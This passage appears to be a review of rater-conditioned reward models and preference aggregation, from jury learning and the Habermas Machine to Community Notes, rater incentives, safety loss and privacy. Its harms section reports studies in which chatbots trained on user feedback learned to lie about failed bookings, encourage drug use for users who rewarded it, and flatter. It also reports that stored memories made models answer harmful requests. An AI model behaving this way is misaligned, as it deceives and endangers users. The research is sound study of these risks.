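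Developers can adjust the jury's makeup to suit the topic, for example by adding more women when a comment is about women's rights. They can also ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose one group's predicted rating is 1.5, another's is 0.8, and an average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury with three members from the first group and nine from the second gives an average of 0.98. Moving one seat to the first group raises the average to 1.03, which changes the verdict to toxic. For larger problems, the system minimises the sum of the squared changes in each group's number of seats, while requiring the verdict to change and the total to stay at twelve.

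Gordon and colleagues asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord or Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could use the juries of 16. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, where 74% of raters were White, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators. Pairs of the original raters had disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

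The paper's "field evaluation" was an online survey, and nobody used the juries to moderate a real community. The 13.6% reflects two changes, because the juries' verdicts came from a different model as well as different people. A jury with the same make-up as the dataset would probably have changed some classifications too. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, the researchers would have needed to run such a jury through the same model. The researchers also didn't test whether the communities would have preferred the new decisions.

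### Predicted votes on group statements

Two systems from Google DeepMind use predicted judgements to help small groups find common ground. They represent each person by a written opinion instead of an identifier, so they work immediately for new people.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked groups of four or five people in the UK for their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model generated 16 possible consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, given the question and that person's opinion. The system combined the predictions for each statement and chose the one with the highest combined score.

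To combine them, the researchers used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, which must be positive, n is the number of people, and α sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean. As α grows, low scores count for more, and W approaches the minimum. (At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, W is the geometric mean.)

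Among the three answers in the earlier table, C wins when α is below 2, B wins when it is above 2, and the two tie at 2 with a W of 6. A never wins, because no setting of α reproduces a majority vote. The formula also assumes that one person's score means the same as another's, which Bakker and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

Participants preferred the chosen statements more than 70% of the time over those of language models that had only received instructions or examples. Using the predicted judgements to choose among 16 statements from the fine-tuned model improved agreement over taking a single one, but the estimated effect was 0.12, compared with 0.40 for the fine-tuning itself. In 40.8% of the rounds where a group started out divided, the system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

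The researchers also left out some people's opinions without telling them. Those people rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than people whose opinions the system had used, though both groups rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the particular opinions in the group. But neither the writing model nor the selection step had the omitted opinions, so the test doesn't show which one caused the difference in agreement.

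Bakker and colleagues compared the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum as aggregation rules, and found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement. They suggest that statements with a high predicted mean already took minority views into account. The rules produce different winners only if the candidates differ in the way that A, B and C do, which may be rare among 16 careful compromises written by a model.

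Bakker and colleagues suggest that a future system could handle thousands of opinions by turning each into an embedding and combining the embeddings. The coffee example shows why developers would have to train such a system on combined embeddings.

The Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), uses a simulated election instead of averaging predicted scores. One language model writes candidate statements. A second, the personalised reward model, predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the rankings to produce a shortlist. Participants then rank the shortlisted statements themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and vote again on revised versions to decide the outcome.

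The voting rule is the Schulze method, which handles cases where majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method compares chains of victories by their narrowest win. The narrowest win in the chain from A to B to C is 6 to 3, while C beats A directly by only 5 to 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B and wins.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule whose result doesn't change when near-duplicates are added, since language models often write the same statement in slightly different words. Borda count, which gives a statement one point for each statement a person ranks below it, lacks this property. Suppose three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. If we add B′, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B wins even though nobody's preference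 between A and B has changed. Under the Schulze method, A still wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that pooled reward models can have the same weakness as Borda count, because the number of variants of an answer in the training data depends on how the developers sampled them.

The experiments with the Habermas Machine involved 5,734 people in total. In one, 75 groups compared its statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen member of the group who received training and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people still agreed with them more than with the mediators' statements after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an expert.

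Discussion through the machine also increased agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question (an 80–20 split scores 60). Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, but didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. It also rose in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

The researchers tested whether the statements favoured the majority by using numerical representations of the texts to place opinions and statements on a scale from agreement to disagreement. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after participants' criticism. Since the voting rule stayed the same, the chance to object seems to have shifted the statements towards the minority. Participants' own views still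 moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, attributes most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election, based on tests that removed parts of the system. Bakker and colleagues' earlier system gained more from fine-tuning its writing model.

The essay also warns that giving every predicted ballot the same weight is fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. If the model misreads people who write in non-standard English, they formally have a vote but little control over it. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them. Larger models won't necessarily solve the problem. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, a reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters predicted participants' rankings better than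 Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose model in 2024 that was not specially trained for the task.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), uses learned rater vectors at a much larger scale. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate them. According to *Community Notes by X*, "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Each contributor rates only a small fraction of the notes.

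The algorithm explains each rating as a sum of four terms, which *Understanding Birdwatch*, a blog post that uses the programme's original name, sets out:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient rater u is, much like the offset in PEBS. The vectors fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and of note n, and their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. The algorithm learns all these values from the ratings, without any data on the raters' politics, yet the vectors largely reflect a political divide.

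In most recommender systems, fᵤ · fₙ is the useful part because it shows what a particular person will like. Community Notes discards it and uses iₙ to decide which notes to show. For example, suppose that μ is 0.4, the raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and the two political sides have viewpoints of 1 and −1:

| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Rating from side 1 | Rating from side 2 | Average if 80% of raters are on side 1 |
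|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Bridging | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The partisan note has the higher average only because side 1 has more raters, but the algorithm ranks the bridging note first because its iₙ is higher. Training strengthens this effect by penalising large values of iₙ more heavily than large viewpoint vectors, so that the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible.

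This caution suppresses some helpful notes. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of them and was highly sensitive to raters' behaviour. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence on the estimate of a note's quality, including those who rate carelessly or strategically, which also slows agreement on good notes. They propose adding a number for each rater that represents how sensitive that rater's ratings are to quality.

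Other platforms have adopted similar programmes. A public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) cites reports that Meta had admitted more than 250,000 contributors to its version, and that TikTok said 80,000 users qualified for its own, Footnotes, at launch. X publishes its algorithm, notes and ratings, which lets outsiders test its programme. Meta and TikTok don't publish comparable data on their contributors, so researchers can't check these figures.

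### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can exploit the mean and the minimum by misreporting, just as they can exploit Borda count. In the first table, C has the highest mean, but rater 1 likes it least. If rater 1 scores C at 1 instead of 5, C's mean falls to 5.33 and rater 1's favourite, A, wins. Under the minimum, B wins if everyone is honest, but rater 3 can make C win by lowering B's score from 6 to 4.

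Raters who only compare answers can't give extreme scores, but they can pretend to be more decisive than they are. For example, if a rater's true score gap between two answers is 1 point but they deliberately pick their favourite 95% of the time, the gap will appear to be 3 points. This triples their influence on an average of scores.

Rankings limit the damage because they don't record how strongly someone prefers one option over another. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* gives this as a reason to prefer the Habermas Machine's election over Bakker and colleagues' averages. Rankings don't remove the incentive to misreport altogether. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule for picking one winner from rankings sometimes rewards a dishonest voter, unless one voter always decides the outcome or at most two options can win.

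In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to give raters an incentive to report their preferences honestly. Each rater divides 100% among the possible answers according to how much they like each one. The system combines these reports into a single distribution and charges each rater an amount that depends on the reports. In the model, raters want a combined distribution close to their own opinion and a low charge. Park and colleagues prove that, with suitable charges, honest reporting is each rater's best strategy whatever the others do, and that the combined result maximises the raters' total welfare.

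The logic resembles a standard scheme from auction theory, in which each person pays for the loss that their report causes the others. Suppose the scores in the first table are honest and show what each answer is worth to each rater in dollars. C wins with a total of $20. It would also win without rater 1, who therefore pays nothing and gets $5 of value. If rater 1 lies about C to make A win, the other two get a total of $10 instead of $15. Rater 1 then pays the $5 difference and is left with $9 − $5 = $4, which is $1 less than with an honest report.

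These schemes assume that raters care which answer wins and can weigh the result against money. This might be true of members of the public voting on how an AI system should treat their own community. It is less true of contract workers, who may never use the product and have more to gain by working quickly than by influencing the model. Charging them for influence would not make them read the answers more carefully.

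### What role the raters play

How developers should treat rater 3's score of 1 for answer A depends on why they asked for it. The score could be a mistake, a warning or a vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles that raters can have and argues that each role calls for different ways of recruiting raters and combining their judgements.

In the role the paper calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. OpenAI's researchers described their labellers for InstructGPT this way and favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels. In the role of evidence, raters help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the role of authority, raters have a right to decide because they represent the people the system will affect, and their decision counts even if the designers disagree.

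| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Usually as error | One verdict, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that someone is wrong | Usually one verdict, such as the majority's |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of what the designers want to measure | The share of people who hold each view |
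| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a conflict to settle fairly | A rule that needs a moral justification |

In the example, if the raters stand in for the designers, rater 3 has probably misunderstood the instructions, and A is the sensible choice. If the question is about a safe dose of medicine and rater 3 is the only pharmacist, C may be right even though most of the panel ranks it last. If the raters have authority, someone must justify either following the majority, which leads to A, or protecting whoever would be worst off, which leads to B.

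The case for a majority vote on factual questions rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such raters, it is right 92% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. Giving more weight to reliable raters can help if developers can tell unreliability from unusual taste.

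*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends separate procedures for different qualities of an answer, because the same raters may need to play different roles. Designers could decide matters of tone, perhaps with evidence of what customers like. Raters could supply evidence about medical facts or what a community finds offensive. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed election, the paper favours letting a representative group decide.

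The paper classes jury learning as an example of authority, but jury learning doesn't fully fit the paper's own account, which requires a random or representative sample. Jury learning lets a developer pick anyone in the dataset as a juror. The jurors also never see the comments they are supposed to be judging. Even if real people have the authority to decide a question, it isn't obvious that a model's prediction of their decision has it too. The Habermas Machine is a better example because its participants vote on the statements themselves.

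Developers could misuse the panel's apparent authority by presenting a decision as the panel's when they chose both the panel and the rule for combining its judgements. The paper warns that this can make the raters, rather than the company, seem responsible for harm. Gordon and colleagues raise the same concern about their own system. They argue that organisations remain accountable for their classifiers' decisions and should publish the make-up of their juries.

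Separate procedures can also conflict, as when one answer is more accurate and another is less offensive. Somebody then has to decide how much each quality counts, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* acknowledges that this raises the same question again: should the designers, people with relevant knowledge or representatives of the public make that decision?

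## Evidence of harm from conditioning on the rater

Predicting each rater's judgement can cause harm even when the predictions are accurate. A model may learn about the raters instead of the task, lose some of its safety training, flatter people, narrow what they read or expose their opinions. Most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as question-answering models, chatbots with memory and recommender systems. The main exception is the loss of safety, which researchers have measured in reward models fitted to individuals.

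### Learning the rater instead of the task

If a worker always phrases correct answers in the same way, a model can learn that habit and predict the labels without learning what makes an answer correct. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested for this in three datasets of language questions in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*. The workers wrote much of the text themselves, whereas reward model raters usually judge text that a model wrote, so the parallel is inexact.

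| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Average change on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −16.7 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −1.1 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −0.8 points |

Pasting the writer's identifier into the text raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA may be due to chance. The model could also recognise prolific writers without an identifier. Its scores for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers were between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

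The last column compares tests on five small groups of unseen writers with random tests of the same size. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for every group. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so each figure is rough, but a drop in all five is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some writers may simply write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues took prolific writers whom the model had not seen, one at a time, and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets but hardly changed in MNLI. The rise suggests that the model had needed to learn the writer's habits.

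Preference data often come from few people too. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reports that five contractors supplied half the data for one OpenAI project and about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for one Anthropic project.

Reward models face a further problem when raters write their own prompts, because people who ask different questions may also like different answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers.

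Suppose experts choose the more detailed answer 90% of the time and laypeople choose it 30% of the time, whatever the question. Experts write 80% of the technical questions and 10% of the everyday ones. The detailed answer then wins 78% of comparisons on technical questions and 36% on everyday ones. A pooled model will learn to favor detail on technical questions, although the type of question doesn't affect anyone's preference. When a layperson asks a technical question, the model will overestimate their chance of preferring the detailed answer by 48 percentage points.

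A rater-conditioned model can avoid this mistake if experts and laypeople each ask both kinds of question. But if experts ask only technical questions and laypeople ask only everyday ones, the data can't show whether the person or the topic explains the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the missing condition overlap, which requires every kind of rater to have some chance of seeing every combination of prompt and answers. Since nobody can show raters every possible text, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest a weaker version that covers only the features of the texts that influence people's choices.

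The simplest remedy is to assign some prompts at random, so that different people judge the same material. Community Alignment partly does this, but PRISM doesn't. A drawback of random assignment is that people may have no real opinion about answers to questions they would never ask.

Geva and colleagues recommend testing on people who contributed nothing to the training data. Developers of a rater-conditioned reward model could adapt it to a held-out rater on one set of topics, then test it on the same rater's judgements about other topics. A sharp fall in accuracy would suggest that the rater's vector had mostly captured the topics, or that the person's taste differs between them. No published study appears to have used such tests to measure how much a rater-conditioned reward model relies on shortcuts such as topic.

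### Loss of safety and reasoning

A reward model can get worse at what it learned earlier when developers train it on new preferences. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on three datasets, then tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones.

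Two of the datasets are synthetic. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and PersonalLLM uses published reward models as users. The third contains choices by the five most prolific workers in OpenAI's summarisation project.

| Training data | Reward model | Users' choices predicted | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 51% to 65% | 92% | 84% |
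| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 49% | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Identifier in the text | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate model for each user | 66% | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 73% | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Identifier in the text | 72% | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Separate model for each user | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| OpenAI summaries | Pooled | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| OpenAI summaries | Identifier in the text | 66% | 93% | 83% |
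| OpenAI summaries | Separate model for each user | 65% | 93% | 84% |

The paper's figures don't show that conditioning on the user reduces safety, although it warns that personalisation can cause up to 20% "safety misalignment". On P-SOUPS, safety fell by 10 points with separate models and by 22 points with the pooled model. Separate models kept more of their safety and reasoning than pooled ones on all three datasets.

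A more likely cause is further training on preferences that have little to do with safety. Contradictory preferences may make the damage worse. The pooled model and the model with identifiers in the text lost the most on safety after training on P-SOUPS, where they learned almost nothing about the users' choices. After training on the real workers' choices, both models that took account of the worker kept their original safety scores.

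Dong and colleagues also tested VPL and a model based on P-RLHF, but report no safety scores for them, so the effect of learned rater embeddings on safety remains unmeasured. With the full summarisation data, the P-RLHF model predicted 68% of the five workers' choices and the pooled model predicted 64%. With only 1,000 comparisons, the P-RLHF model predicted 57% and the pooled model 59%.

Information about a person can also make a model less safe without any retraining, by making a harmful request look innocent. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this intent legitimation in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. In one of their examples, a chatbot has stored that a user goes hiking, so it treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires and answers it.

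Researchers gave five language models harmful requests, with and without three memories retrieved from a user's ordinary conversations. They tested five memory systems. With GPT-4o, the share of requests that received a harmful answer rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 9.0% to as much as 30.9%. The smallest average increase, with GPT-4o-mini, was from 23.1% to 26.8%. Harmful answers increased mainly when the memories matched the subject of the request, for example when memories of money worries accompanied a request about financial crime.

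These systems read memories as text and don't use a rater-conditioned reward model. Such a model could fail in a similar way if a user's past choices made it reward compliance with dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues, who developed the sparse-expert reward model, warn that fitting a model too closely to one person could bypass safety constraints.

Barreto and colleagues argue that the language model itself limits the harm when the personalised reward model only chooses among its answers. If every answer is accurate and safe, the choice mostly affects things like style. But this protection weakens as the number of candidates grows. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, a set of 40 contains at least one unsafe answer 33% of the time, and a badly fitted reward model may choose it. If developers train the policy on the personalised scores, it can become less safe than the original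 model.

Cai and colleagues suggest combining personalised rewards with a shared safety model that filters out unsafe answers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) similarly recommends separate checks against strictly enforced guidelines. Under these proposals, a user's preferences affect only the choice among acceptable answers, so no user's score can make up for a safety failure. Guo and colleagues reduced harmful answers in memory systems by adding a step that checks whether personal information has made a harmful request seem legitimate.

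### Flattery and manipulation

A policy that can tell users apart can learn to manipulate only those who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a separate reward model.

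The conversations covered four situations. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage violence or drug use when users wanted support for it. When users asked for advice about a risky action, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it agreed with extreme opinions. When a booking tool failed, it falsely told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. Most of these behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

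In a second therapy experiment, most users rewarded good advice and a small share rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. The simulated background usually described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that clue.

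Average scores can miss this. Suppose ordinary users give good advice 0.8 points and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the 2% of users who are easily swayed give good advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

| Policy | Average score | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.790 | None |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 | All |
| Encouragement only for the easily swayed | 0.802 | 2% |

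A pooled reward model that doesn't distinguish between these users scores good advice much higher than encouragement, so the policy gives good advice to everyone. An accurate rater-conditioned model scores encouragement higher for the vulnerable 2%. Pooling can therefore protect vulnerable users by giving their preferences little weight. This protection fails if the prompt reveals which users are vulnerable, as it did in the experiment.

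Williams and colleagues consider paid raters harder to exploit than users because a language model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. Giving the policy a rater embedding removes that protection. They also expect models trained separately for each user to make targeting worse, though they did not test this.

The remedies tested worked only partly. Adding general safety data improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In another remedy, a second language model removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the problem, especially when only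 2% of users were easily swayed.

The newer *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of user profiles in the current style without further training. The researchers gave 14 language models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement with doubtful claims, and counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that deserved correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average.

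The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person changed the rate little, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points. So the increase seems to depend on relevant personal information, not on extra text alone. The users were invented, and an AI system graded the answers, though it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

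*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that user memory profiles were associated with more agreement, but it found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined whether people favour flattering answers. They measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

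These averages could hide large differences between raters. A few people in Community Alignment may strongly prefer flattery while others dislike it, and a rater-conditioned model would learn both preferences. Since the dataset has rater identifiers, researchers could measure this directly, but the study reports no results for individual raters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for factual correction. A rater-conditioned reward model could similarly use the rater's vector for tone and length and a shared score for accuracy. Developers would also need to test the policy with the profiles of people who reward flattery, since the harm might not show up in an average over all users.

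### Reinforcing views and stereotyping people

A person can receive one-sided answers even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Suppose half of users choose the answer supporting a political proposal 60% of the time, and the other half choose the opposing answer 60% of the time. A pooled reward model scores the two answers equally, so everyone has an equal chance of seeing either. A rater-conditioned model scores the answer on each person's preferred side 0.405 points higher. If the penalty τ for moving away from the original language model is 0.1, the ideal policy shows people their own side 98% of the time.

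Training has turned a mild preference into an almost exclusive one. If developers collect new comparisons from this policy, users will rarely see an opposing answer, so they will have few chances to show that they sometimes prefer one. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on a person's past feedback may similarly amplify extremes.

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) compare this risk to feedback loops in recommender systems, which can narrow a person's tastes over time. They also warn that society could become more polarised if many people receive one-sided answers. Their paper classifies risks but doesn't measure how often they occur. No published experiment appears to have followed real users to see whether a rater-conditioned reward model changes their views.

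Personalisation might also widen the range of views that people encounter. Barreto and colleagues argue that it could represent minority views that pooled models exclude, and help people who hold those views take part in public debate. Its effect on the breadth of debate depends partly on whether users still see other views. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends that political answers recognise a user's views but introduce alternatives where appropriate.

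A reward model can stereotype new raters when it has too little information about them and relies on their group's preferences instead. In jury learning, for example, predictions for someone with few ratings depend heavily on group embeddings. If 65% of a group prefers formal answers, predicting that preference for every member misjudges the other 35%. Kirk and colleagues object to such profiling even when it is accurate on average, because it can categorise people without their consent and limit their freedom to define their own identity.

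Using a similar person's preferences may not improve predictions. Dong and colleagues tried giving each new PersonalLLM user the reward model of the most similar existing user.

| Comparisons from the new user | Pooled model | Most similar user's model | Group Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% | 85% |
| 300 | 74% | 75% | 85% |

Group Preference Optimization worked well here by inferring each new user's preferences from that user's own comparisons. The users were simulated, but the result fits the earlier studies of real raters, in which past judgements were more informative than demographics.

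Even when it conditions on the rater, a shared model can still predict the choices of people with unusual tastes less accurately than a separate model would. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, the P-RLHF model 57% and a separate model 71%. VPL also scored 35%, and it matched the pooled model's accuracy for all eight users, which is consistent with posterior collapse.

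*PAFO* (2026) proposes a training method that improves predictions for poorly served groups without making them worse for others. It acknowledges that badly chosen groups could hide the people who need help most. Reporting accuracy for each rater avoids that problem if each rater has enough test judgements.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of limits on personalisation. Laws would forbid some outputs for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company would set further limits, for example on extreme political content. Users could then adjust the rest, such as reading level and style. These limits would prevent some harmful outputs but wouldn't guarantee varied ones, because an answer can be lawful, polite and one-sided. Developers would also need to show each user some answers that score poorly under that user's vector, which would broaden what people see and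 test whether the vectors are right.

### Privacy

A rater's vector summarises their opinions, so an anonymous identifier may not protect their privacy. In a model with readable features, someone who obtained the vector could see that the rater dislikes religious answers or favours one side of a political dispute. Wang and colleagues warn that more interpretable preference patterns are also easier to misuse.

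Hiding a rater's vector may not keep it private. In Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model, someone who knew the features and could see the rater's personalised scores for enough suitable pairs could solve for the weights that make up the vector. With 32 features, 32 pairs could be enough. The weights wouldn't reveal the rater's name by themselves, but someone could fit a second vector to judgements made elsewhere under a real name and look for a match.

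No published study appears to have measured how often such attacks succeed on the rater vectors in reward models. The closest evidence comes from recommender systems. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reviews research showing that user vectors can leak private attributes and that rating patterns can link a person's accounts across datasets. Its own experiments show that revealing which items a system's vectors represent can help re-identify users. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) presents a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether particular preference data were used in training.

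The risk probably varies with what the vector contains. Raj's slopes and offsets were almost unrelated to demographics, so they would reveal little about a person's demographic group. Movva and colleagues' weights for cultural or spiritual reflections, which varied with politics, could reveal more. A longer vector that predicts more of a person's choices will usually reveal more about them.

Differential privacy offers a formal protection by limiting how much one person's data can change the result of training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply it to all the labels from one rater:

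P( M(D) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ O ) + δ

M is the randomized training procedure. D is the dataset, D′ is the same dataset with one rater's labels changed, and O is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of the rater's labels as with the other.

The traditional way to provide this protection is to reverse some labels at random. If a rater has m labels, each one stays unchanged with probability σ(ε/m). At ε = 1, that probability is 73% for a rater with one label, 51.3% for a rater with 19 (the median in PRISM) and 50.4% for a rater with 67 (the median in Community Alignment). This makes the labels almost random for the most active raters, from whom a personalised model could learn most. In theory, quadrupling the number of labels per rater doubles the error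 this method causes.

Zhang and colleagues average the training signal from each rater, remove outliers and add noise to the combined result, instead of reversing labels. Quadrupling the number of judgements per rater halves the method's theoretical error. The method outperformed other ways of protecting whole raters in tests on sentiment and summarisation. However, it treats prompts as public, so it doesn't protect people who reveal something private in prompts they write.

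*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies differential privacy only while training the reward model, then derives the policy from that model. The method outperformed earlier private methods on Anthropic's HH data. HH has no rater identifiers, so this test couldn't assess how well the method protects a rater's contributions as a whole.

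Both methods protect pooled reward models, and neither can simply be extended to a rater's own vector. Suppose someone wants to know whether a vector belongs to a person with one set of tastes or a person with exactly the opposite tastes, and both are equally likely. If the vector met the guarantee above with ε = 1 and δ = 0, their best guess would be right at most 73% of the time. But a useful vector should reveal the answer almost every time, because its purpose is to predict that person's choices.

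Developers could therefore apply differential privacy to the shared features and keep each person's weights on their own device, where Barreto and colleagues' model can estimate them. If a company must store the weights, Cai and colleagues recommend anonymising the data, storing less about each user and keeping it for a limited time. Paid raters would need similar protection, because their employer may be able to link their identifiers to their names.
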